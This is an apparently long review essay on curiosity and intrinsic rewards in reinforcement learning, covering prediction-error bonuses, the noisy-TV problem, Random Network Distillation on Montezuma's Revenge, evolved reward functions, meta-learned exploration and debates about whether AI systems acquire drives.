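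Even so, the large experiments of the following decade mostly went back to rewarding prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. A year later, Burda and colleagues wrote that methods existed but needed a lot of computation and were hard to scale.

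*Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 14 intrinsic rewards on a small problem. At each step, an agent chose one of several hidden quantities to sample, and a separate learner for each quantity estimated its average. Some quantities were easy to predict, some drifted, and some were too noisy to learn, and the agent received no notice when they changed. Simple rewards for the amount of learning, such as the size of the change in an estimate, produced useful behaviour if each learner was "introspective", meaning that it raised its own rate of learning when progress was possible and lowered it when it was not.

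Suppose a learner moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards every sample, and the agent is rewarded for how far the estimate moves. On pure noise, a sample 10 away from the estimate moves it by 1. The estimate never settles, so the agent keeps earning a reward for random movement. If the learner has cut its rate to a thousandth, the same sample moves the estimate by only 0.01, and the agent has little reason to stay with the noise.

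### Leaving the noise out of the prediction

Pathak and colleagues kept error as the reward but changed what the model has to predict. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module first converts the recent game images into features, a list of 288 numbers. One network receives the features from before and after an action and guesses which action the agent took. Training adjusts the features to make this guess easier. A second network receives the earlier features and the action, and predicts the later features. The intrinsic reward is

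(η/2) × ‖predicted features − actual features‖²

where the double bars mean the distance between the two lists, and η is a scaling factor. Leaves moving in a breeze give no clue about which button the agent pressed. Training therefore has no reason to represent them in the features, and their movement should add no error.

The researchers tested the module in VizDoom, a research version of the first-person shooter Doom, using a map of nine rooms. The agent earned one point for finding a vest and nothing for anything else. When it started 270 steps from the vest by the best route, an agent rewarded only for finding the vest failed, while the curious agent learned the task quickly. From 350 steps away, the curious agent achieved a perfect score in two runs, but each method was run only three times.

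They then covered 40 percent of the agent's view with white noise. The curious agent still achieved a perfect score, but a version that predicted raw pixels did much worse. They also replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, and none of those agents reached the vest. Extra reward alone did not help, so the benefit came from what the curiosity reward measured.

This method filters out only noise unrelated to the agent's actions. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested noise that the agent can cause, using a maze of nine rooms with a reward only in the last. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the room, while agents with a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agents an action that changed its channel at random.

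An agent with a remote control for a television can produce its own surprises without going anywhere. The television drastically slowed learning, even for agents that used the features from the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. But in long enough runs, agents sometimes learned to reach the last room consistently.

Other experiments have reproduced the problem. *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022) describes an agent using BYOL-Explore, a later error-based method, that immediately got stuck repeating an action that produced noise. In *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), a "television" replaced about half of the agent's view with random values. An agent rewarded for prediction error alone visited far fewer places, but an agent whose reward discounted the noise was almost unaffected. Designers who anticipate the problem can therefore avoid it in at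 least some settings.

### Curiosity without a score

The television was one part of a study that covered 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. Burda and colleagues mainly wanted to know what agents would do with curiosity as their only reward. They also removed the signal that a game had ended, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, rewarding an agent just for staying alive is enough for a high score. Without the signal, dying only returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because their models already predicted the start well, so returning there earned little curiosity reward.

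In Breakout, the curious agents also broke bricks, since every hit left a more complicated arrangement that was harder to predict. In a two-player version of Pong with a curious agent on each side, rallies eventually became so long that the game software malfunctioned. An agent in Super Mario Bros. discovered 11 levels when the researchers ran 2,048 copies of the game in parallel.

Depending on the features, the curious agents scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games. Random play is easy to beat, and in a few games, such as Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agents did worse. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity suits many games because designers make them lead players from one new thing to the next. This is plausible, and it limits what the scores can show about curiosity in places that nobody designed to be interesting.

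### Montezuma's Revenge

The best-known test of these rewards is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys to open doors. Even a perfect player may go hundreds of steps between rewards. An agent acting at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and escapes the first room once every few million. Early neural networks that did well on many other Atari games could not reliably escape that room.

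Marc Bellemare and colleagues made a large advance in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) by rewarding a program for reaching situations it had rarely visited. Counting visits directly doesn't work well in a video game, because almost every image differs slightly from all the others. They instead trained a model to estimate how familiar an image was, and measured how much that estimate rose after the model saw the image once more. From the increase they calculated a "pseudo-count", N, which they used in place of the number of earlier visits. The bonus was roughly 1/√N, so a situation with a pseudo-count of 4 earned 0.5 and one with 100 earned 0.1. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, their agent explored 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and its best score was 6,600.

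In 2018, Burda and colleagues introduced Random Network Distillation (RND), another way to combine novelty with prediction error. A neural network with random, fixed parameters turns each game image into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has seen, and its error is the agent's bonus. The error tends to be low on familiar images and high on unfamiliar ones. Because the fixed network always gives the same output for the same image, the second network never has to predict a random event.

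The researchers compared agents trained on points alone with agents that also received a bonus based on either RND or errors in predicting the next observation. The scores are averages at the end of training.

| Game | Points alone | With next-observation error | With RND | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
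| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

Agents trained on points alone had once scored almost nothing in Montezuma's Revenge, but by 2018 they reached about 2,500, around half the human average. Agents trained with RND scored well above the human average, and Burda and colleagues believed it was the first method to achieve this without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

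The agent did worse with the bonus for next-observation error than with no bonus. The researchers had made the game slightly random by sometimes repeating the agent's previous action. At the edge of a room, the model could not predict whether one more step would take the agent through, so the agent went back and forth between two rooms. The unpredictable crossing had the same effect on the agent as a television.

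The RND agent also explored when trained on the novelty bonus alone, without points, and consistently found more than half of the rooms. It explored most when training also counted the bonuses it could expect after a game ended, and one run of that version reached 21 rooms. It scored some points because it needed keys to reach new rooms. An agent trained on both points and the bonus often found 22 rooms but rarely finished the level. The last room lies behind two locked doors, and the level has only four keys for six doors, so the player has to leave two easier doors closed and save the keys. Opening a door earns points immediately, and the bonus for what lay further on was too small to make up for waiting.

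RND is not completely immune to noise either. In *Beyond Surprise* (2023), the agent in a maze could watch a noisy television at any time, and RND gave its highest rewards for watching it. This makes sense if each burst of static looks like a new image, because fixing the target removes randomness in the answer but doesn't stop unfamiliar images from appearing endlessly. Yet in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, RND explored a whole maze whose blocks moved at random, while BYOL-Explore got stuck on the blocks' motion.

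A machine can also learn to play Montezuma's Revenge without a novelty bonus, even though the game had become the main argument for rewarding curiosity. Burda and colleagues note that several groups had already matched or beaten human experts by training agents on demonstrations of expert play. Those demonstrations are force-fed data, since other people chose the path. The comparison is not entirely fair, because those groups did not add random action repeats, so their agents could benefit from the game always responding in the same way.

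Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, addresses a weakness in novelty bonuses that they call detachment. An agent may visit a junction until the bonus runs out and then leave, with nothing to draw it back even though an unexplored corridor starts there. Go-Explore takes a direct sequence of actions back to a chosen state and then explores from it, so the program can return to the edge of what it knows without relying on a bonus that may have run out.

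### The same bonuses in other games

Results like these raise the question of how far they depend on one game. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) tested several bonuses on the same learning program, Rainbow, and trained every agent on 200 million frames. For comparison, they also trained Rainbow with no bonus, using only the occasional random actions of the epsilon-greedy rule.

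The bonuses clearly helped on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents with a bonus consistently reached 2,500 points, and the 2016 pseudo-count method reached 5,000, while epsilon-greedy did poorly. But on five of the six hard games, agents with bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and on Gravitar epsilon-greedy beat the other methods by a significant margin. On easier games, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while RND and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched epsilon-greedy.

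Ali Taïga and colleagues convincingly explain part of this. Researchers labelled the games "hard" after trying them with an older, weaker learning program. A better learner with the same simple exploration can now do well on some of them, so progress that people credited to curiosity may have come from better learners.

The comparison has limits. The RND experiments mostly used 1.97 billion frames, nearly ten times as many. Ali Taïga and colleagues also left out other techniques that had contributed to RND's results, and they tuned the bonuses only on Montezuma's Revenge. A bonus that takes a long time to become useful would do poorly under these conditions. But even in the longer experiments in the table above, RND made little or no difference in three of the six games. It made a large difference in the other three, Montezuma's Revenge, Venture and Private Eye. These bonuses help with particular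 kinds of problem, but the evidence doesn't show that learning in general requires them.

### How far this resembles curiosity

Ady and colleagues argue that these programs are also poor models of curiosity in people and animals. They begin with someone who buys a mystery novel, reads it in a few days, and goes back to the bookshop for another. This reader wants to know something specific, such as who committed the crime. Ady and colleagues call this specific curiosity and identify five properties of it that they think machines should have.

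A person with specific curiosity acts to get the missing answer. In one experiment, researchers posted a trivia question beside a lift with a notice that the answer was in the stairwell, and more people took the stairs. The curiosity ends when the person gets the answer, and can end sooner if something else takes their attention. People still look for new questions, for example by buying puzzle books. Over the years, their curiosity builds on what they already know, so a tennis player and a mathematician come to wonder about different things.

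An agent receives an intrinsic reward only after it has made a new observation, so the reward becomes attached to a place that is no longer new. This makes the agent more likely to go back there, whereas a curious reader doesn't return to the last page of a novel to look for a different ending. Going back can help the agent confirm a result or step by chance into unknown territory, but nothing in the reward represents a question or a plan for answering it.

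This description seems right, though it overstates the contrast in one respect. Most novelty bonuses fade with repetition, so they reproduce something like satisfied curiosity. Ady and colleagues report that psychologists have done little to confirm that human curiosity stops when people get their answer. They have also built an agent with three of the five properties, but it works in a simple grid, and they wrote some of its hardest abilities by hand, including recognizing that there is something it doesn't know. A novelty bonus can be useful without resembling human curiosity, so the difference matters mainly to anyone who would infer from the name that these agents have a curious person's motive.

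### Robot arms in 2026

Researchers still use prediction error as a reward, usually with some correction for noise, and have also applied the idea to training language models, which a later section covers. A recent example from robotics is DySCOVER, which Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026) present in *Learning to See through Action*. They trained simulated robot arms to move in front of a fixed camera so as to improve a network that compresses and reconstructs the camera's images. The arms received no reward for doing a task.

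DySCOVER's reward has two parts. One is the error in reconstructing the new image, which favours unfamiliar views. The other concerns a model that predicts the result of each movement. Using that model's raw error encouraged large, jerky motions, because big movements are hard to predict. The researchers therefore trained another small network to estimate how much error to expect, and rewarded only the excess:

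max(0, log(actual error) − log(expected error))

The full formula adds a tiny constant to each error to keep the logarithms stable. If the actual and expected errors on static are both 1.0, this part of the reward is zero. An error of 1.0 where the network expected 0.5 gives about 0.69. The formula avoids most of the trouble with noise, but it does not measure learning progress. When the error on a learnable pattern falls from 1.0 to 0.8 and the expected error is still 1.0, the formula gives zero even though the model is learning.

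After 10 million steps with DySCOVER, the robot reconstructed images with 14.5 percent less error than with the reward for unfamiliar views alone. DySCOVER matched that reward's final accuracy after about 4 million steps. When the researchers put objects in the scene, the robot's arms moved them more often and further with DySCOVER. Random movement produced the worst results, with about 26 percent more error than the reward for unfamiliar views.

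So choosing their own data helped these robots, at least compared with collecting it at random. Zarifis and colleagues did not compare DySCOVER with a set of images chosen by a person, which would be the comparison most relevant to force-fed data. They also leave for future work whether the better vision helps a robot do anything else.

### Taking the rewards away

Burda and colleagues took away only one of the agents' two benefits, the points, so their experiment does not show that the agents pass the removal test. The agents went on looking for new rooms and new arrangements of bricks, but they still received the novelty bonus, and they had learned to explore because training had rewarded them for it.

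Pathak and colleagues trained an agent on the first level of Super Mario Bros. with curiosity as its only reward, then moved it to the third level. There it reached a point it could not get past. Its model had already learned everything before that point, so the curiosity bonus fell almost to zero. As training continued, the agent's average distance dropped from 319 to 98. The researchers cautiously compare this to boredom.

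The figure of 319 came from running the agent on the third level without further training. Reward could no longer affect its behaviour, yet it got much further than agents trained on that level from scratch, which averaged 42 at best. It had acquired a tendency to explore, which continued as long as nothing changed the agent. Such a habit can make a removal test misleading. When training resumed and exploration earned almost nothing, the agent gradually lost the habit.

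There is another reason to doubt that an error-rewarded agent values learning. In the three-screen example, the learnable pattern earned only 2.4 over three viewings because the model improved, and it would have earned 3.0 if the model had learned nothing. An agent that could switch off its model's learning would therefore get more reward by staying surprised, though the agents in these experiments had no such switch. Rewarding learning progress works better here, since a model that never improves earns nothing, but the agent still has no reason to keep what it has learned once the improvement stops.

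In all of these programs, a person chose to reward novelty, error or progress and wrote the formula. The programs show that designers can build a working curiosity drive and that it sometimes greatly affects what an agent discovers, but not that an agent would acquire one if nobody had written it in, or if an automatic search had chosen the reward.

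## Agents in which curiosity was selected or learned, not written in

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that evolution must have produced intrinsic preferences of some kind, since nobody wrote a reward function for animals. If selection can produce a curiosity drive in animals, it might produce one in software too. That would support Zero Powers's claim better than a bonus that a programmer added. Researchers have looked for such a drive by letting an automatic search choose an agent's rewards. They have also rewarded agents only for results, to see whether the agents learn to explore.

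### Letting a search choose the reward

In the 1940s, the psychologist Clark Hull proposed that all animal behaviour comes from bodily needs such as hunger, or from things an animal has learned to associate with meeting those needs. This drive theory made built-in curiosity unnecessary, because an animal could learn to like exploring if exploring had led it to food. Food would be the primary reward and exploring a secondary one.

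One theory holds that animals learn to value exploration because it leads to primary rewards such as food. Singh, Lewis, Barto and colleagues reviewed the evidence against it in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will cross an electrified grid to reach a new space. Children explore soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring brings rewards. A secondary reward loses its attraction unless the primary reward keeps following it, but exploration stays attractive without one. The researchers concluded that evolution had built the motive in, and they ran two experiments to show why it would.

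The experiments used a framework that Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, had introduced in 2009. It separates the reward an agent learns from and the fitness of the agent's life as a whole. The search looks for

the reward function r that maximizes E[F(h)]

where h is the full history of an agent's life while it learns from r, F(h) is the fitness of that life, and E averages over many lives in different environments. The agent receives only r. An obvious candidate for r is a reward for fitness itself, and the experiments tested whether anything else does better.

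In one experiment, the agent lived on a six-by-six grid with boxes in two of the corners. The boxes stayed in place throughout an agent's life, but different agents had them in different corners. A closed box contained food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, and the agent could eat only during that step. The box then opened fully and the food escaped. At each later step, the box had a 10 percent chance of closing again with new food inside. An agent's fitness was the number of meals it ate.

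Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. In the "constant" condition, an agent lived for 10,000 steps and closed boxes always held food. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its life. These were the best reward functions:

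| Agent's situation | Constant food | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Full, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Full, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

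Both functions reward eating. They also give a higher value to having just opened a box, although that increases fitness only if the agent then eats. With constant food, a hungry agent gets 0.1 or 0.2 for opening one. In the other condition, the agent gets −0.01 instead of −0.05, which is enough to make opening boxes worthwhile.

With the second of these functions, the agent spent the foodless half of its life running between the boxes and opening them. By the time food appeared, it had learned the routes and could start eating at once. An agent with the best reward based on food alone mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. That wasted time, because an open box took ten steps on average to close and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

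Some reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but this was no improvement, because those agents didn't stop to eat.

### Why the food reward was not enough

The food reward would have been enough if the agent had unlimited time in an unchanging world. The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward will follow each action in each situation. Singh and colleagues point out that these estimates eventually become accurate, so an agent that lived long enough would learn that opening boxes leads to food. But 10,000 steps is generally too short for that, so the search found a reward function that already reflected what all the environments had in common, which is that food comes from newly opened boxes. Each agent then had to learn only where its own boxes were.

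The same reasoning suggests why a young animal would be born with a curiosity drive instead of learning one. By the time it learned from experience that exploring is useful, the years when exploring helps most would be over.

The reason was different in the other experiment. A simulated bird lived on a three-by-three grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one of them. The bird could see the worm only from the same square. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird planned its moves using a model learned from experience, but the model's predictions were based only on what the bird could currently see. After finding a worm in a corridor, the bird expected to find another in the same place.

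The search could combine a reward for eating with a reward for actions the bird had not taken recently. The second reward was proportional to 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same square. The value of 1 − 1/c is 0.5 for an action last taken two steps ago and 0.99 for one last taken 100 steps ago.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on neglected actions | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
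|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating typically found one worm and then got stuck, so it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. A longer life would not have helped much, because the fault was in its model. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic reward is to make up for an agent's limitations. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who argued that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best if it cared only about its number of descendants. An agent without that understanding benefits from caring about intermediate things like eating. This fits the earlier finding that a planner has no use for a curiosity drive if its probabilities are right.

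These experiments come close to showing curiosity arise by itself, but the researchers helped. They let the reward depend on the state of the boxes and the time since each action, and the second resembles the bonus that Sutton wrote into Dyna-Q+. The search could have given either of them no weight, but it gave them a lot. So selection for results will favour a curiosity drive in a limited agent if one is available. The experiments don't test whether selection would have produced a reward for neglected actions without this help.

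### Learning to explore from task reward alone

An agent can also learn to explore without any reward for exploring. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent trains to act well in one environment. In meta-reinforcement learning, it trains on many related environments and has a memory of what it has done in the current one. No fixed sequence of actions suits all the environments, so training favours parameters that make the agent use early results to choose later actions. After training, its parameters are fixed, but the agent still adapts to each new environment because its memory changes.

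Suppose each game has three new levers and lasts 30 pulls. An agent that always pulls the left lever gets only an average lever's reward. An agent that tries all three and then stays with the best gets more, so training strengthens whatever led it to try them. Several groups had built agents of this kind by 2017.

In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) propose three conditions under which an agent trained only to maximize reward will learn to explore: the environment must repeat, so that old information stays useful; the agent must remember its earlier experience; and training must credit actions for rewards that come much later. They compare the agent to a child playing hide-and-seek, who checks unfamiliar places because knowing the hiding places will help her win later rounds.

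Their agent was a small language model, Llama 3.2, which they retrained to estimate the value of each action from a record of earlier actions and rewards. The agent always took the action with the highest estimate, and nothing rewarded it for exploring. In one test it chose among three levers, each of which gave a reward with a fixed probability. After every episode, new levers might replace the old ones. The scores below run from 0, for choosing at random, to 1, for always knowing the best lever.

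| Average episodes with the same levers | Epsilon-greedy | Thompson sampling | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 1 | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.04 |

The agent outscored both hand-written methods. This is less surprising than it looks, because those methods are designed to do well in the very long run and these games were short.

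The agent's score also depended on its memory. The agent read its record as tokens, each encoding part of an action, an observation or a reward. It scored about zero with room for 32 tokens and 0.55 with room for 64. More memory did not always help, since the agent did slightly better with 256 tokens than with 1,024.

The researchers then used Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a grid with holes in it to reach a goal. Reaching the goal in t steps earned 1/t, so shorter routes earned more. The agent scored 0.67 when a grid lasted 30 episodes on average and slightly below zero when it lasted one. In one grid they examined closely, the agent moved outward from the start in the early episodes and later kept mostly to paths that led to the goal. In some trials it never found the goal, or wasted time walking into walls. In others it found the goal early by luck and stopped exploring.

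Rentschler and Roberts say that exploration vanishes when they remove either the repetition or the memory. Their main evidence is the score, which doesn't measure exploration directly. If the levers change after every episode, or the agent forgets its results, even an agent that tried every lever would score about zero, because it couldn't use what it had learned. The scores show that exploring no longer helped, so training gave the agent no incentive to explore. They are weaker evidence that the agent stopped exploring.

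Their third condition proved unnecessary in the lever game. An agent trained to maximize only the current episode's reward explored about as well as before. They suggest that when the record is short or confusing, the network's estimates vary haphazardly, so different levers look best at different times. As the record grows, the estimates settle. The result resembles Thompson sampling, though they acknowledge that they have no theory to establish this. In Frozen Lake, however, ignoring later episodes reduced the score from 0.67 to 0.41. If their explanation of the lever game is right, the agent explored without a curiosity drive or a derived motive, because it always chose the lever that looked best and its estimates kept changing.

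The training data are also relevant to the argument on the Extropians list. Rentschler and Roberts trained their agent on recordings of a program acting at random, so the agent had no part in choosing its data. Through this force-feeding, which Zero Powers had presented as absurd, the agent learned to seek information for itself.

*Towards a Unified Framework for Investigating Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2026 project, examines how curiosity might emerge from an elementary drive to survive, or from useful goals more generally. Its first experiment trained agents to collect rewards, not to survive. Each agent started in a room with few rewards and an object that gave none. Visiting the object unlocked a room with more rewards at the other end of a corridor. The object's position and identity varied between trials, so agents had to learn to visit whatever was new rather than look for a particular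 object in a particular place.

Several kinds of neural network learned the task and became attracted to the object. The researchers call this an intrinsic preference for an unrewarding item. That seems premature, because an agent trying only to reach the richer room would also go to the object first. To test this, researchers could disconnect the object from the door and measure how long the attraction lasts.

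### When curiosity pays, and when a group can do without it

The reader of Soares's essay who defended supplied data regards curiosity as one more ability that training will produce if and only if it raises reward. On this view, the environment must contain things that the agent doesn't know but could learn. The environment must also change, because otherwise training can build the right responses into the agent, but not so fast that what the agent learns is out of date before it can use it. The agent must be able to remember what it finds and do something with it. The reader observes that plants are never curious and that grazing animals are not very curious. The agent must also live long enough for the benefits of learning to outweigh the effort, which may be why the young are more curious than the old.

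The experiments above support most of these conditions. Repetition and memory are the first two that Rentschler and Roberts proposed, and the levers in an earlier section showed why exploring isn't worthwhile over a short horizon. The experiments with the boxes showed that a longer life doesn't always make built-in curiosity more useful. In a very short life, an agent has no time to benefit from curiosity, but in a very long one, it can learn everything from the food reward. A built-in drive is most useful in between, when the agent has time to use knowledge but not enough time to discover that seeking it is worthwhile.

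The benefits of learning have to outweigh the effort within an animal's own life, because most of what it learns dies with it. Machines that pool their results, as the same reader suggested, avoid this limit even if they aren't curious. Suppose random actions turn up something useful once in 100,000 steps. An animal that lives for 10,000 steps has about a 10 percent chance of finding it. A thousand robots that share their records would find it after about 100 steps each on average, and all of them could then use it.

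Developers can also do the exploring in simulation. The reader gives the example of robots trained in simulators that change the details of the body and surroundings each time. The robots learn to adjust quickly to these changes, and a real body is just one more variation. Such a robot still tries a few movements to find out how its legs behave, but only because the information helps.

This argument works best when machines do similar things in similar places. A thousand robots that all take the same route will make the same observations, so sharing them adds little. Random actions also rarely lead to a discovery that requires a long series of correct steps, as in the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A group that faces such a problem needs some way to direct its search, but the people or software in charge of the group could provide that direction.

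### Selection without survival

In *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, Drexler (2025) argues that people expect machines to have drives because every intelligence they have known evolved biologically. His argument starts with biological selection, which acts on whole organisms that either survive to reproduce or don't. All of an animal's mental abilities exist because they helped its ancestors survive and reproduce, or were by-products of something that did. An animal also has to act to stay alive, whereas a program can sit unused for a year and still work.

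In machine learning, developers select the parameters, network designs and training methods that do the job best. Unlike a failed organism, which leaves nothing behind, each unsuccessful state of a network in training helps determine the next adjustment. Drexler therefore expects what he calls responsive agency, in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task and otherwise pursues nothing. He compares this selection to the breeding of dogs and cattle for usefulness and good temper, which has often left them less able to survive in the wild.

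Drexler revised the essay in January 2026 and retitled it *The Resource Frame*. Both versions allow for exceptions in which training produces a system that acts on goals. He calls this "contingent agency" because it depends on choices that developers could make differently.

AI Safety Book's *Evolutionary Pressures* takes the opposite view. It predicts that evolutionary pressures over the coming years will favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning those that are good at getting themselves reproduced. The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals must vary, pass on their traits, and reproduce at different rates because of them. AI development probably meets these conditions. But *The selfish machine* points out that the conditions don't specify why some variants reproduce more than others. Selection by a breeder who keeps the gentlest dogs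 meets them, and so does selection by a cold winter. Drexler better describes AI development so far, since people decide which systems to copy, though that could change if systems came to control their own copying.

Drexler's argument removes survival as a reason to expect curious machines, but developers might still select for curiosity because it is useful. In the experiments with boxes and worms, every life had a fixed length, so no agent could outlive another. The researchers selected reward functions by a task score, the number of meals, and those that encouraged curiosity still scored highest. Drexler says that developers keep the training methods that reliably produce useful systems. If adding a curiosity drive makes systems more useful, developers will keep it.

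### How a useful action acquires value

A reinforcement learner can come to treat something useful almost as if it were a reward. Many such agents store an estimate, called a value, of the reward that will follow from each situation. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, gives the standard equation, which for a fixed sequence of events is

V(now) = R(now) + γ × V(next)

where R is the immediate reward and γ is the discount, the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an agent looks something up, which brings no reward, and then uses what it found to earn a reward of 1. The value of the look-up is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Walking over to the place where it can look things up is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

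The agent learns these values by correcting its estimates after each step:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (R + γ × estimate for next − old estimate)

where α sets the size of the correction. The table shows the estimated value of the look-up over six trials with α at 0.5. In one case the agent starts with no knowledge. In the others it has already learned the correct values when the experimenter removes the reward.

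| Trial | Reward present, agent learning | Reward removed, training continues | Reward removed, training has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.90 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The look-up keeps its value on the first trial because the agent must first revise its estimate of what follows. Further training then gradually erases that value, just as a secondary reward loses its value for an animal when the food stops coming. A planner, by contrast, would recalculate the look-up's value as zero as soon as it learned that the reward was gone.

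The erasure can also stop partway. If the agent has something else to do that is worth 0.3, it will switch to that after the fourth trial, when the value it assigns to the look-up has dropped to 0.28. That value then stays at 0.28, because the agent corrects it only when it looks something up.

### Whether the habit is a final value

After training stops, the agent keeps looking things up indefinitely without reward. Arguably, the look-up now has final value for it. The agent has no plan in which the look-up leads to a reward. It has only a number attached to the look-up, and it would give up any other reward worth less than 0.9 to do it. It would pass even the strict version of the removal test, because a small penalty for looking can't distinguish a habit from a love of knowledge.

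An experimenter might be able to tell whether an agent values knowledge for its own sake by making every look-up return nothing. The agent in the table would keep going, because its stored value is attached to the act of looking something up, not to what it learns. It would also ignore a new source of the same information, since it has no stored value for using that source. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake should abandon the empty source and try the new one.

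Varied training could make a habit behave more like a value. The agents that had to find a different object on every trial could not rely on a number attached to one object or place, so they had to respond to novelty itself. The lever agent is flexible in another way, because it chooses more consistently as it gains experience of the current levers, even though its parameters are fixed. But its exploring fits the length of the games it trained on. With one pull left, it would presumably still try an uncertain lever, even though exploring would no longer be useful, unless its record indicated that the game was about to end.

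Some animals seem to give up food for information they cannot use. Gershman describes a 1974 experiment in which pigeons could choose an option that always led to food or one that did so only half the time. After they chose the uncertain option, a green or red light signaled whether food was coming. The pigeons preferred this option, even though it gave them half as much food and the light could not change the outcome, so they pass the penalty test. They also pass something like the test with blank pages, because they strongly preferred the certain food when the lights no longer predicted anything.

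Gershman has an explanation that doesn't involve valuing knowledge. He proposes that agents are attracted to outcomes that are better than they expect, which he expresses as

U = V − V̂

where V is the true value of pursuing a goal and V̂ is the agent's current estimate. If a look-up is worth 0.9 and the agent's estimate is 0.45, its attraction is 0.45. Once the estimate reaches 0.9, the attraction is zero and the agent chooses another goal. An agent built on this rule would keep setting itself goals that it had not yet mastered. Pigeons that underestimate the uncertain option would find the lights a pleasant surprise on average, so they would seek them out.

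The same rule predicts that agents with inflated expectations will avoid information. Gershman notes that people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the genetic test. Wanting knowledge for its own sake gives a person no reason to prefer good news, though someone can want knowledge and still dread a diagnosis.

The agents in the box experiment are better candidates for having a final value than the agent with the frozen habit. They kept opening boxes through 10,000 steps without food, while still learning. Learning could not erase their attraction to boxes, because it was part of the reward function and did not depend on an association with food. The search kept the reward for opening boxes because this led to food, but the agents were rewarded directly for opening them.

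Barto and his colleagues have argued that an animal's reward signals come from inside the animal. By the same reasoning, the reward these agents received each time they opened a box was part of the agent, though one could object that it was something they were given. Taking it away would change the agent instead of testing it, much as removing a rat's interest in new places would change the rat.

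The agents still did not value knowledge. An agent received the box reward even for opening a box it had opened a thousand times before. The bird's reward led it back to any corridor it had neglected for long enough, even if it had nothing left to learn there.

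## Language models that are fed their data first and rewarded later

Zero Powers brought up force-feeding in 2000 to argue that nobody could engineer a superintelligence without curiosity. Force-feeding has since become the usual way to begin training a language model. The model first learns from text people have collected, and only later from rewards for what it writes. An older plan for a learning machine used rewards much earlier.

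### Turing's child machine

The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) estimated that about sixty programmers would need fifty years to write a program that could pass for an adult in conversation. He suggested instead writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

Turing proposed teaching the machine partly through rewards and punishments. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely to. Turing noted that these definitions "do not presuppose any feelings on the part of the machine", which is also true of reward in modern reinforcement learning. He had taught one such machine a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

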